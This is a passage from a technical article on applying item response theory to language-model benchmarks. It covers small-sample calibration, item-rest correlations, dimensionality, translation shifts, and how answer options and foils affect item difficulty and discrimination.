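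Takayama and Shimizu fit the two-parameter model to pass-or-fail answers and probabilities together. A probability of 0.60 counts as six tenths of a pass and four tenths of a fail. In one simulation, they began with 100 models that had only pass-or-fail answers to 100 items. Adding 50 models with probabilities gave slightly smaller errors in the item parameters than adding another 100 with pass-or-fail answers. When they instead started with 100 models with probabilities, adding some with pass-or-fail answers at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives both kinds of answer equal weight even though pass-or-fail answers are noisier.

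These gains depend on the simulation's assumptions that probabilities vary less between repeated measurements than pass-or-fail answers do, and that both have the same average at a given ability. Real data can violate the second assumption badly. For 22 models with both kinds of record on MMLU, the average probability of the correct option was systematically lower than the share of correct answers. For example, a model that gives every correct option a probability of 0.60 and always picks the most likely option scores 100%, but its average fractional response is 0.60.

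Probabilities may also be a poor guide to how a model will answer. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which examines cultural knowledge in language models, compared how well option probabilities and pass-or-fail answers predicted answers not used to estimate the item parameters. Pass-or-fail answers did better under both estimation methods. The paper suggests that the probabilities are noisy and badly calibrated.

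Option probabilities are unavailable for many strong models because some developers' interfaces do not return them. Models that reason before they answer have no direct equivalent, since the probability of an option immediately after the question is not the probability of giving it after reasoning. A saturated subtest therefore tends to lack fractional responses for the models it fails to separate. The tester can instead use the share of passes over several runs, but that share is still 1 for a model that always passes.

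### A procedure for ten to thirty models

The cut-offs below are rules of thumb, since the right choice also depends on how widely the models' abilities are spread.

1. Compare the matrix with any published totals, and set aside the items that every model passes or every model fails. Report how many there are. An item in this group has only a limit on its difficulty. If 30 models with an ability of 0 all pass it, for example, the difficulty is below about −2.0 with 97.5% confidence.

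2. Count the families as well as the models. Thirty models from four developers may be worth little more than ten independent ones.

3. With about ten models, or with more that belong to only a few families, use pass rates and item–rest correlations and stop there. A correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.8 with ten models, and from about 0.05 to 0.7 with 30. Such values cannot rank items by quality, but a clearly negative one is a good reason to check the answer key.

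4. With 20 to 30 models of varied ability from several families, fit a Rasch model with priors, by marginal maximum likelihood or Bayesian estimation. Two items of middling difficulty have to differ by about one unit before the difference is reliable, so it makes more sense to sort items into easy, middling and hard than to rank them.

5. Use the two-parameter model only as a check at this size, with a prior on the logarithm of discrimination. If a conclusion holds under one item-response model and not the other, the data are too thin to support it.

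6. Publish an interval for each difficulty, along with the priors and the typical error from simulating the fit. Then repeat the calibration without each family in turn and report how far the difficulties move.

Leaving out discrimination has little effect on how models rank. Using 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found that the two-parameter model fitted clearly better than the Rasch model by both AIC and BIC, but their ability estimates had a correlation of 0.995. Discrimination matters more when picking the best items for a shorter test, which requires a hundred models or more, or item parameters from someone else's larger calibration.

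## What fitted item parameters show about benchmarks in use

Researchers have published item analyses of many well-known benchmarks, using anywhere from seven models to more than a thousand. Some of the smaller studies estimate far more than their data can support.

### Twelve models and 41,871 items

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). They used a neural network to fit the four-parameter model. Very easy and very hard items tended to have the lowest discrimination. Few items had a difficulty above 1, while the strongest language models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had estimated abilities above 3.

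These estimates come from only 12 models, eight strong and four small, so each item has 12 pass-or-fail answers from which to estimate four parameters. Twelve such answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so at least nine in ten items have exactly the same results as some other item. Any difference between the estimates for two items with identical results comes from the fitting procedure. Zhou and colleagues checked stability by refitting on random subsets of the items, and the new estimates correlated with the original ones at between 0.74 and 0.95. But every refit used the same 12 models, so the check does not show whether other models would produce similar parameters.

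The finding about extreme items is plausible but weakly supported. If 11 of the 12 models pass an item, the estimated steepness of its curve depends on a single failure. The averages for whole benchmarks only partly fit the pattern. GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, both hard, have the lowest average discriminations, 0.86 and 1.07. But Chinese SimpleQA is harder on average than GPQA Diamond, and its average discrimination of 1.45 is the third highest of the 11 benchmarks.

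The low difficulties are also doubtful. When strong models fail an item, the four-parameter model can fit the failures with either a high difficulty b or a low upper limit d. On TheoremQA the average upper limit was 0.50, meaning even a perfect model would fail half the time. Zhou and colleagues interpret such limits as signs of vague or flawed questions. But with eight strong models, a flawed item and a very hard one can produce the same answers.

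### MMLU, MMLU-Pro and an art history test

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses a simpler method with more models. It introduces OpenEval, an archive of models' answers to individual items. It computes pass rates and item–rest correlations for 567 MMLU items, using 66 models from before November 2023, and for 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of MMLU, using 72 models from after June 2024.

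| Pass rate | MMLU items | Average correlation | MMLU-Pro items | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

Every model got the same result on the remaining 22 MMLU-Pro items, so their correlation is undefined. Averaged over the other items, the correlation is 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro. It is also higher for MMLU-Pro within every band of pass rates, so item difficulty alone does not explain the difference. The models may explain part of it, though, because the two groups come from periods that do not overlap and may differ in their spread of ability.

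The hardest MMLU items have an average correlation of about zero with models' other scores. Guessing would produce this, because if no model knows the answer, passing depends on luck. Such an item may be sound and start to separate models once some of them can solve it. But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing should give a pass rate of about 0.25. A rate well below that suggests that one of the wrong options attracts models, that the answer key is wrong, or that the scoring rule rejects some correct answers.

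Across repeated draws of 72 models from a pool of 122, an MMLU-Pro item's correlation had an average standard error of about 0.07. An item at −0.05 could therefore easily have a true value slightly above zero. Leaving out any one developer's models hardly changed the order of the items.

Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026), in *EduArt*, gave 12 models 871 art history questions from Italian school exercises and American examinations. All 12 models passed 40 of the questions, 37 of which were multiple-choice items with one correct option. The researchers correlated each of the other 831 items with the total score, which is nearly the same as the item–rest correlation on a test this long. They rated 684 items as good (a correlation of at least 0.30) and 59 as poor (below 0.10).

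The ordinary multiple-choice items had the highest average correlation of any format, 0.61, but they did not separate the top five models, which scored between 94.3% and 96.5% with overlapping confidence intervals. Much of the high correlation comes from the weakest models, since Pixtral Large scored only 28.6% and GPT-5.4 Nano 62.7%. An item that only Pixtral Large failed would have a correlation of about 0.65 with the models' average scores across formats, even though it would not distinguish among the other 11 models.

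### Reading a negative correlation

On a test of a single ability, a negative item–rest correlation should occur only by chance. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the Rasch model, and the argument works for any items that more able models are more likely to pass. Under local independence, ability is the only link between a model's answers, so across a group of models, passing one item can't make passing another less likely. An item's covariance with the rest of the test is the sum of its covariances with the other items, so it can't be negative either.

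A negative value in real data therefore means that the item's curve falls, the test measures more than one ability, some answers depend on each other, or the sample of models was unrepresentative by chance. The options the models chose help distinguish these cases. *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026) describes a useful check from a human test. The tester groups the test-takers by their scores on the other items and plots how often each group chose the key and each foil. Here are invented results for 30 models on an item whose key is A.

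| Option | Weakest ten models | Middle ten | Strongest ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (key) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the three groups are scored 1, 2 and 3, choosing the key, A, correlates with the score at −0.28, and choosing the foil, B, correlates at +0.57. With 30 models, the 95% interval is −0.58 to 0.09 for A, which includes zero, and 0.26 to 0.77 for B. The foil's positive correlation is therefore clearer evidence of a wrong key than the key's negative correlation. *Automated item evaluation* (2026) lists the rules of a human testing programme that immediately rejects an item if a foil correlates more strongly with the total score than the key does. The programme also rejects any item whose own correlation is 0.05 or lower.

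A benchmark's builders can often repair such an item instead of dropping it. Nine strong models may all choose the same plausible wrong answer, so the builders should ask an expert to answer the question without seeing the key. If the expert also chooses B, the key is probably wrong.

If the ten strongest models had split evenly between A and B, the question would more likely be ambiguous. To check, two experts can answer it independently and explain their choices. If both options are defensible, the question needs rewriting. On items with free answers, the scoring rule may be at fault, for example because it rejects a correct number written in an unexpected format. To find this, someone has to read several strong models' full answers, which takes longer than checking the question and the key.

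A second ability usually affects several items at once, so the tester can look for one by correlating the suspicious item with each of the others. If it correlates positively with some and negatively with the rest, the next step is to find what the positively correlated items have in common, such as a topic, a passage or the answer "No". These items may all be sound and belong in a separate subtest.

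When few models are tested, a low or negative item correlation may well be due to chance. Suppose all 20 items on a subtest have a true correlation of 0.3. With ten models, about four items will have a negative correlation by chance, and with 30 models about one will. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) calculates item–rest correlations for 30 scenarios from seven models and marks the five below 0.2 for removal. With seven models, a correlation of 0.2 has a 95% interval from about −0.65 to 0.83, so those five scenarios may be as good as the others. The remedy is to test more models, preferably from other developers, before deleting any items.

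Questions with suspicious statistics often prove faulty when experts inspect them. Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in nine benchmarks using three measures, including each question's correlation with the total score, and experts inspected the most suspicious ones. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the inspected questions had clear flaws. An earlier human review had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, so about 9% of randomly chosen questions there would be flawed. Correcting such flaws can greatly change how models rank near the ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest GSM8K score of the models compared before the questions were revised, and the second-highest afterwards.

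On GSM8K, the three measures found many of the known flaws quickly but missed others. They also can't detect a fault in an item that every model fails. The analysis of Humanity's Last Exam with 29 models had to set aside 85 such items out of the 513 it covered. Some may be very hard and others may have wrong answer keys, and only someone who can solve them can tell which.

### High discrimination at the wrong difficulty

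Fitting item parameters to a large group of models solves many of the estimation problems, but the parameters still describe the whole group. Liu and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to 134 leaderboard entries, using the 468 SWE-bench Verified tasks that were informative for the full set of entries. The 164 tasks that still separate the top ten entries have an average discrimination of 1.82. The other 304, on which the top ten all succeed or all fail, have a higher average of 2.52. A tester who kept the tasks with the highest discrimination would therefore tend to discard those that still separate the top entries.

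Most of those 304 tasks are solved by all of the top ten systems. They have high discrimination because they separate the weak systems of 2023 from later ones very well. How the tasks are grouped also contributes to the gap. When a task's curve is steep, nearly every system whose ability is above the task's difficulty passes, so the top ten are likely to agree. A shallow curve makes it more likely that one of the ten fails by chance, which puts the task in the informative group.

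An item's difficulty determines whether its discrimination is useful for a given comparison. Suppose one task has an average discrimination of 2.52 and a difficulty of −1, while another has an average discrimination of 1.82 and a difficulty of 2. For a system with an ability of 2, the first task provides information of 0.003 and the second 0.83, about 250 times as much.

Across all of SWE-bench Verified, test information peaks at an ability of −0.62, below the median system. It falls from 278 for a median system to 118 for one in the range of the top ten, where systems are hardest to tell apart, so the standard error of ability rises from 0.060 to 0.092. A harder test can have the same weakness. On the 428 usable items from Humanity's Last Exam, the average pass rate was only 17%, yet information peaked at −0.35 and fell sharply above zero, where the strongest of the 29 models were.

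Zhou and colleagues compared choosing items by discrimination with choosing them by information. Scores on the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination had a variance of 0.18 across strong and weak models together, but the variance rounded to zero among the strong models alone. When the strong models were ranked on the 1,000 items with the most information, their order had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a ranking based on people's preferences, compared with 0.24 for the full set of items. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the study chose the items using the answers of the same few models that it then ranked. But the failure of the high-discrimination items to separate strong models agrees with the SWE-bench result, which is based on 134 systems.

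### One ability or several

Fitting these parameters requires assuming that a test measures one ability. The student project *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* concludes that this is true of Humanity's Last Exam. Its main evidence is a hierarchical omega of 0.998, where 1 would mean that a single ability accounts for everything the items have in common. The project calculated this index from the discriminations in a one-ability fit, so it could hardly reveal a second ability. If all 428 items had a discrimination of only 0.3, the same formula would still give 0.97.

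The project's better evidence is that subject labels such as "chemistry" and "mathematics" explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers, which counts against a separate ability for each subject. But abilities can also cut across subjects. In the OpenEval data, a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that models tend to pass or fail together, found four main dimensions in MMLU-Pro. They seemed to correspond to kinds of task, such as multi-step calculation and simple recall, and items from the same subject often belonged to different dimensions. These task labels are tentative because GPT-5 proposed them and the researchers then revised them.

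Sometimes the extra dimension is unrelated to the skill the test is named for. The archive also contains a simple deduction test from the bAbI collection, which asks which animal another animal is afraid of. A similar analysis divided its items almost perfectly by correct answer. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models therefore differed partly in their tendency to name certain animals.

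Luo and colleagues found the same thing on a much larger scale, with 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. They extended the Rasch model by placing each model and item on a two-dimensional map. The further a model is from an item, the lower its chance of passing, so two models with the same general ability can have different chances on the same item. Within a task, items often clustered by their correct answer, most clearly in tasks with yes-or-no answers.

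One model based on Phi-3 and another based on DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same number of correct answers, 3,253 and 3,239, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was right. This alone doesn't prove that there are several abilities, because two equally able models that each had an independent 56% chance on every item would disagree on even more, about 2,800. Luo and colleagues found stronger evidence in a separate analysis of 100 models. They first allowed each model its own tendency towards each answer in each task, and adding the map still improved predictions of held-back answers in all ten trials. The models therefore differ in more than general ability and answer habits.

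These habits can strongly affect rankings. Removing the estimated contribution of answer habits moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th, although the median change across all models was only 61 places. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better. In an experiment with 17 models, a similar adjustment reduced the rank correlation with the ranking obtained by scoring the full text of the options from 0.98 to 0.88.

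Answer habits matter even for a saturated test, although a habit of answering "Yes" can't produce a perfect score unless "Yes" is always correct. Calibrating the test requires weaker models. If those models tend to answer "Yes", items whose correct answer is "Yes" will look easier than they are, and the difficulty estimates may be misleading for models without the habit.

### When the language changes

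Translating an item can also change its parameters. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested 102 models on 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. They fitted item-response models separately for each language and compared the results.

The order of item difficulty was moderately similar across languages, with an average rank correlation between two languages of about 0.5 on both benchmarks. For discrimination, the average was only about 0.1. Discrimination is harder to estimate, so some of this disagreement is probably noise. But Dhar and colleagues also calibrated the items on two separate halves of the models and found strong agreement within each language, which suggests noise is not the main cause.

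They then tested for differential item functioning, which means that an item became harder or easier than the change of language alone would explain. They used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty rankings to put each language on the same scale as English, and tested the rest. On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the tested MMLU questions had shifted significantly. The average shift across both benchmarks would change a model's chance of passing an item by about 22 percentage points when the item's difficulty was close to the model's ability. Swahili had the highest share of shifted MMLU questions, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest share of shifted mathematics problems, at 63%.

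A poor translation can cause such a shift, and a bilingual expert can check the translation by comparing the two versions. The shift may also occur because the item requires a second ability. All the models in the study had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and a small model may be good at arithmetic but bad at reading Swahili. A problem with unusual vocabulary would then be much harder in Swahili than in English even if the translation were perfect. Larger models might show smaller shifts.

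A test builder who calibrated one of ToMBench's 20-question subtests in English could use the item difficulties as a rough guide to the Chinese version, but would need to re-estimate the discriminations from answers in Chinese.

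## How a foil changes an item

A test builder can make an item that is too easy harder by changing only the wrong options, or foils. In the piano item, all three foils are unpleasant feelings, so a model that knows only that winning is pleasant can pick "proud" by elimination. The item can't distinguish that model from one that understands pride.

A foil that no model chooses does not make the item harder. If weaker models choose a foil and stronger ones reject it, the item becomes harder and discriminates better. If the strongest models choose it, the most likely explanations are that the answer key is wrong or that the item has two defensible answers.

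In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) use very weak foils to find faulty items. They replace all the foils with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the key obvious. Human reviewers then check the items that models still get wrong. Models may fail these items because the question is ambiguous or the key is wrong, but replacing the foils can also cause the failure.

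### A curve for every option

The item-response models in the earlier sections treat all wrong answers alike. In 1972 the American psychometrician R. Darrell Bock published the nominal response model, which gives each option its own curve:

P(k) = exp(sₖθ + tₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼθ + tⱼ)

P(k) is the chance that a model of ability θ chooses option k, and the sum runs over all the options. Option k has weight exp(sₖθ + tₖ), and its chance is its share of the total weight. The slope sₖ sets how the weight changes with ability, and the intercept tₖ sets how attractive the option is at an ability of 0. Only differences between options matter, because adding the same number to every slope or every intercept leaves the chances unchanged.

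Suppose an item has a key with slope 1.5 and intercept 2.6, and three weak foils with slope 0 and intercept 0. Each foil has a weight of 1 at every ability. At an ability of −1, the key's weight is exp(1.1), or 3.0, the same as the three foils combined, so the chance of passing is one half. This is the item from the 20-item subtest, with a = 1.5 and b = −1.

Now replace one weak foil with a strong one that has slope 0 and intercept 6.35, which gives it a weight of about 570.

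| Ability | Key, with weak foils | Each weak foil | Key, with strong foil | Strong foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 (model A) | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 (model B) | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The item's difficulty rises from −1 to 2.5, the ability at which the key and the strong foil have equal weight. A and B used to pass almost every time, but now their chances of passing differ by 36 percentage points.

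A foil has to be extremely attractive to do this. One with a weight of 20 would take 56% of the choices at an ability of 0. Most examiners would consider that a great success, but A would still pass 92% of the time. Fooling average models is therefore poor evidence that a foil will help at the ceiling.

*Microstate Response Model* (Lee and Jo, 2026) shows that an item's discrimination at any ability is the key's slope minus the average slope of the foils, weighted by their shares of the wrong answers. This difference is 1.5 in both versions of the example. A dominant foil with a slope of −0.5, which appeals less to abler models, would raise the discrimination to 2.0, while one with a slope of 0.5, which appeals more to them, would lower it to 1.0.

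If the foils' average slope exceeds the key's, the item's discrimination is negative and the pass rate falls as ability rises. A fitted foil with a steeper slope than the key is therefore a reason to check the answer key.

Bock's model has no floor for guessing, so when the correct answer has the steepest slope, the predicted chance of choosing it falls towards zero for very weak language models. Lee and Jo account for guessing by giving the correct answer a second hidden term, which covers language models that choose it without knowing it is correct. The three-parameter model is a special case of their approach.

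### What the choice of foil reveals

In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted Bock's model and an extended version of it to 189 language models and 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. They used the probability that each model assigned to every option immediately after the question, without any reasoning, rather than a single choice. In one science item, the correct answer is "the Sun", but models with partial knowledge tend to favor "Saturn". A model that chooses "Saturn" probably has a different ability from one that chooses a less plausible foil, even though both score zero.

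Recording which foil a model preferred, rather than only whether it answered correctly, increased item information by 101% on average. Fei and colleagues also estimated abilities from wrong answers only, and the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking based on all the data.

Ability estimates from Bock's model alone had a rank correlation of 0.83 at best with a ranking based on people's preferences, compared with 0.87 for plain accuracy. The extended version reached 0.92. It adds terms for how confident each language model is, which answer positions it favours, and how it responds when an item is too hard for it.

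These gains are averages over a wide range of abilities, and they would help less on a saturated test. Doubling the information that the 20-item subtest provides about model A would lower A's standard error only from 1.43 to 1.01. If A passes every item, it has made no wrong choices to analyse, though its option probabilities might still help where they are available.

### Counting choices

Option curves typically need at least 200 test-takers, according to *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed, 2009). Few benchmark calibrations include that many models, but a table of choices, like the one used earlier to spot a wrong key, shows much of the same information. Here are invented results for 60 models.

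| Option | Weakest 20 | Middle 20 | Strongest 20 | Share of all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 6 | 11 | 17 | 57% |
| Foil 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 25% |
| Foil 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17% |
| Foil 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

By convention, a foil works if at least 5% of test-takers choose it. Tarrant and colleagues also require that weaker test-takers choose it more often than stronger ones. Foils 1 and 2 meet both criteria, while foil 3 fails the 5% rule and could be deleted with little effect.

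Only foil 1 still attracts any of the strongest models. An examiner would probably prefer foil 2, since its share falls from 40% in the weakest group to zero in the strongest. But when a test has reached its ceiling, the tester should look for foils like foil 1, and then check that the models choosing them are wrong.

Song and Park note that the 5% rule has an exception for items with a pass rate above 90%. If 95% of models choose the key, only 5% of the choices remain for the foils, so at most one foil can satisfy the rule. Nearly every foil on a saturated test would fail it, but that doesn't mean they are all badly written, because some may still attract weaker models.

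The rule is not very informative when few models are tested. With ten models, a foil chosen by only one of them has a selection rate of 10%. A foil that one model in ten would choose has a 35% chance of being chosen by none of the ten.

### More options or better ones

Even professional examiners seldom write three good foils for one question. In 1993 Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing reported in *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* that items seldom have more than three useful options, counting the key. Tarrant and colleagues' summary of the study says that it covered 477 items from four tests, and that 38% of the foils each drew fewer than 5% of students.

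Tarrant and colleagues examined 514 four-option items from nursing examinations in Hong Kong. Only 52% of the foils worked, and only 14% of the items had three working foils. Foils in medical examinations also often failed the 5% rule. The failure rate was 55% in *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* and 68% in *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations*.

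Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) reports that Michael Rodriguez recommended three options in a 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of research. Tarrant and colleagues report that going from four options to three made items slightly easier on average, by 0.04, and raised discrimination by 0.03 and reliability by 0.02. Removing a foil that hardly anyone chooses does almost no harm to an item.

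Items with working foils tend to be better. On all seven nursing tests, items with three working foils correlated more strongly with the total score (0.28 to 0.40) than items with none (0.06 to 0.24). Tarrant and colleagues point out that this is partly true by definition, because a foil that weaker students prefer makes the item discriminate.

Much of the rest reflects difficulty. In a dentistry question bank, Vij, Herbert and colleagues (*Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education*, 2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between an item's number of working foils and its discrimination. The number of working foils no longer had a significant effect after they allowed for the pass rate and other features, including how evenly the wrong answers were spread. This fits the calculation from Bock's model, in which a strong foil helps mainly by changing the item's difficulty.

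Extra options can also help by making a lucky guess less likely. With four equally attractive options, the guessing parameter c is 0.25, and with ten it is 0.10. Under the three-parameter model, item information at θ = b is

I = (a²/4) × (1 − c)/(1 + c)

The last factor is 0.60 for c = 0.25 and 0.82 for c = 0.10, so going from four options to ten raises the information by 36% for a model at the item's difficulty. With a = 1.5, the increase is 140% for a model two units below the difficulty. It is only 20% for model A, which is three units above the difficulty and can answer nearly every item without guessing. If all 20 items in the example had ten options instead of four, A's standard error would fall from 1.65 to 1.51.

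Even this gain requires the new foils to attract models that are guessing. Adding six absurd options to a four-option item leaves c at 0.25. Foils that resemble each other are nearly as bad because, as Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) point out in *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests*, a test-taker can eliminate several of them at once with the same piece of information.

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared five-option and 11-option versions of 300 school mathematics problems. The accuracy of GPT-4o and the Llama models didn't differ significantly between the two. Some other models did better with five options, and Gemma showed the largest differences. More options therefore make a test better at measuring models that guess, but only foils that tempt strong models raise the difficulty to those models'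 level.

### The 20-item subtest with five new foils

Suppose the builders of the subtest find strong foils for five of its 20 items, raising the difficulty of those five from −1 to 2.5. The other 15 items don't change, every item still has a discrimination of a = 1.5, and no correct answers come from guessing.

| | Model A (θ = 2) | Model B (θ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score on the 15 old items | 14.8 | 15.0 |
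| Expected score on the five revised items | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Expected total | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Information from the old items | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Information from the revised items | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Standard error of ability | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The five revised items provide 87% of the information about A and 97% about B. Before the revision, the standard errors were 1.43 for A and 3.00 for B. The revision lowers the chance of a perfect score from 80% to 0.3% for A and from 95% to 14% for B.

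A single sitting would still often fail to distinguish the two models. B scores higher than A in 82% of sittings, up from 19%, but they tie in 12% and A scores higher in 6%. The true difference of one unit is only 1.2 times the standard error of the difference between their estimated abilities.

B is also unlikely to reach the six-item lead that the exact McNemar test requires, because the subtest has only five hard items. B would have to pass all five while A failed them all, and A would also have to fail an old item that B passed. That happens in about 0.3% of cases. If the builders gave all 20 items such foils, the McNemar test would detect the difference 48% of the time.

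The example also understates guessing. If c were 0.25 for every item, the standard errors after the revision would be 0.82 and 0.77.

### Models that don't need the options

The calculation assumes that each new foil misleads model A about two thirds of the time. But if A works out the answer before it looks at the options, it only has to find the match, however plausible the foils are. A foil can then affect A only when A's own answer is wrong. If that wrong answer is among the options, A will select it. If it isn't, A may detect the mistake and try again. For such a model, foils can make an item at most about as hard as the same question without options.

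Models sometimes use the options for more than random guessing. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without options. They measured how far each model's multiple-choice score exceeded the score expected from its free answers plus random guessing. For example, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly without options should reach 85% with four options, by guessing a quarter of the rest correctly. If it scores 90%, the extra five points come from using the options in some other way.

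Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do much better on multiple-choice questions than their free-answer performance would predict. When models had to reason before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores predicted free-answer performance well. Harder options did not reliably reduce the advantage of reasoning after seeing them, and for some models they increased it.

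Some models can answer many items correctly from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed 12 models the options without the questions. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science benchmark whose items usually have four options. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), GPT-5.6 chose the correct answer to 52.4% of 400 legal items without seeing the questions. Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.3%, and DeepSeek R1, at 23.1%, did no better than chance.

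A model can exploit carelessly chosen foils to find the answer from the options alone. Balepur and colleagues describe an item that asks which of four things could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, the correct answer, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer this way. The change made the options more alike, which is also standard advice for human examinations, though this was a single item.

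Often the model used more knowledge than that. In a sample of written reasoning about ARC items, models sometimes tried to guess the hidden question. Their guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where they then chose correctly, but in only 9% of those where they failed. Such a model may well know the science that the item tests, so success without the question doesn't prove that the foils are bad. (Nor does the written reasoning prove how a model reached its answer, although it passed several consistency checks.)

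Answer options can also mislead models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed them from HiToM, a theory-of-mind benchmark, and found that reasoning models became substantially more accurate, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning dropped from 55.7% to 51.0%. When the reasoning models could see the options, they often stopped working through the story and looked for reasons to justify one of the choices. So foils can lower the scores of models that might otherwise solve the problem. Whether this improves a test depends on whether abler models resist the foils better, which a lower score alone doesn't show.

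### Do models fall for the intended foils?

Foils that work on people may have no effect on models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) gives an example in which many students chose one foil, but the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B assigned it almost no probability. Using a smaller model or adjusting the probabilities did not solve the problem.

*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 800 visual puzzles with foils built around particular mistakes. It has eight types of puzzle, such as recognising a rotated object or predicting where the holes will be when someone unfolds a punched sheet of paper. A foil may show a mirror image instead of a rotation, so a wrong choice reveals which mistake the test-taker made. People averaged 80%, while the best models scored below 50%.

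For the rotation and paper-folding puzzles, Sinha and colleagues checked whether models that answered wrongly tended to choose the foil designed to resemble the key. Each item had three wrong options, so by chance a third of the errors would fall on that foil. They found no evidence that more did, either overall (p = 0.44 for rotation and 0.52 for paper folding) or on any single item after correction for multiple tests. In the same analysis, people's errors departed significantly from chance on paper folding (p = 0.014) but not on rotation (p = 0.073).

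Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models' errors were spread roughly evenly. The data fit that conclusion but don't rule out that the intended foil drew moderately more errors than an even spread would give. The 95% interval for the intended foil's share of errors, calculated from their regression results, is about 26% to 50% for rotation and 28% to 43% for paper folding.

The models' low accuracy also limits what we can conclude about strong models. The seven models with published choice shares on these puzzles scored between 15% and 36%, and guessing would give 25%. A model that is mostly guessing should choose the mirror image about as often as any other wrong answer. A model that can do most of the rotation but confuses left and right would choose it more often, but few of these seven seem able to do that much of the rotation.

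Errors were less evenly spread across foils in *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on nonverbal social reasoning in early childhood. It includes questions with one foil written by an expert and two generated by the model Qwen3-VL-32B. The expert's foil attracted only 22.1% of the errors, while the generated ones averaged 39.0% each. The pattern was nearly the same for Qwen models and other models. However, the analysis did not establish that every generated foil was wrong, and a partly correct foil would also attract errors.

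## Building harder foils and checking the revised test

Experts take a long time to write a foil that is wrong but still misleads strong models, so benchmark builders have tried to automate the work. Most of their studies report how far scores fell, but a lower average is not evidence that a test separates models better. Suppose the answer key for the 20-item subtest listed a wrong option as correct on five items. Models A and B would both drop from 20 to 15, so the test would look much harder, but the two models would still tie.

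### From four options to ten

In early 2024 several leading models scored between 86% and 87% on MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder version, *MMLU-Pro*. They gave MMLU's questions to eight small models and dropped the 5,886 (42%) that more than four models answered correctly. They then added problems from a science website and two collections of university-level problems. GPT-4-Turbo wrote six extra foils per question, which raised the number of options from four to ten.

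Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged suspicious options, and experts who checked them found 2,266 foils that were actually right answers, nearly one for every five questions in the final test. After the experts removed these foils, 83% of the 12,032 questions still had ten options.

Scores on the revised test were 16 to 33 percentage points lower than on MMLU. GPT-4o, the best model tested, fell from 88.7% to 72.6%, and GPT-4-Turbo from 86.5% to 63.7%. Scores also varied less with the wording of the prompt, generally by about 2 points across 24 prompts, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU.

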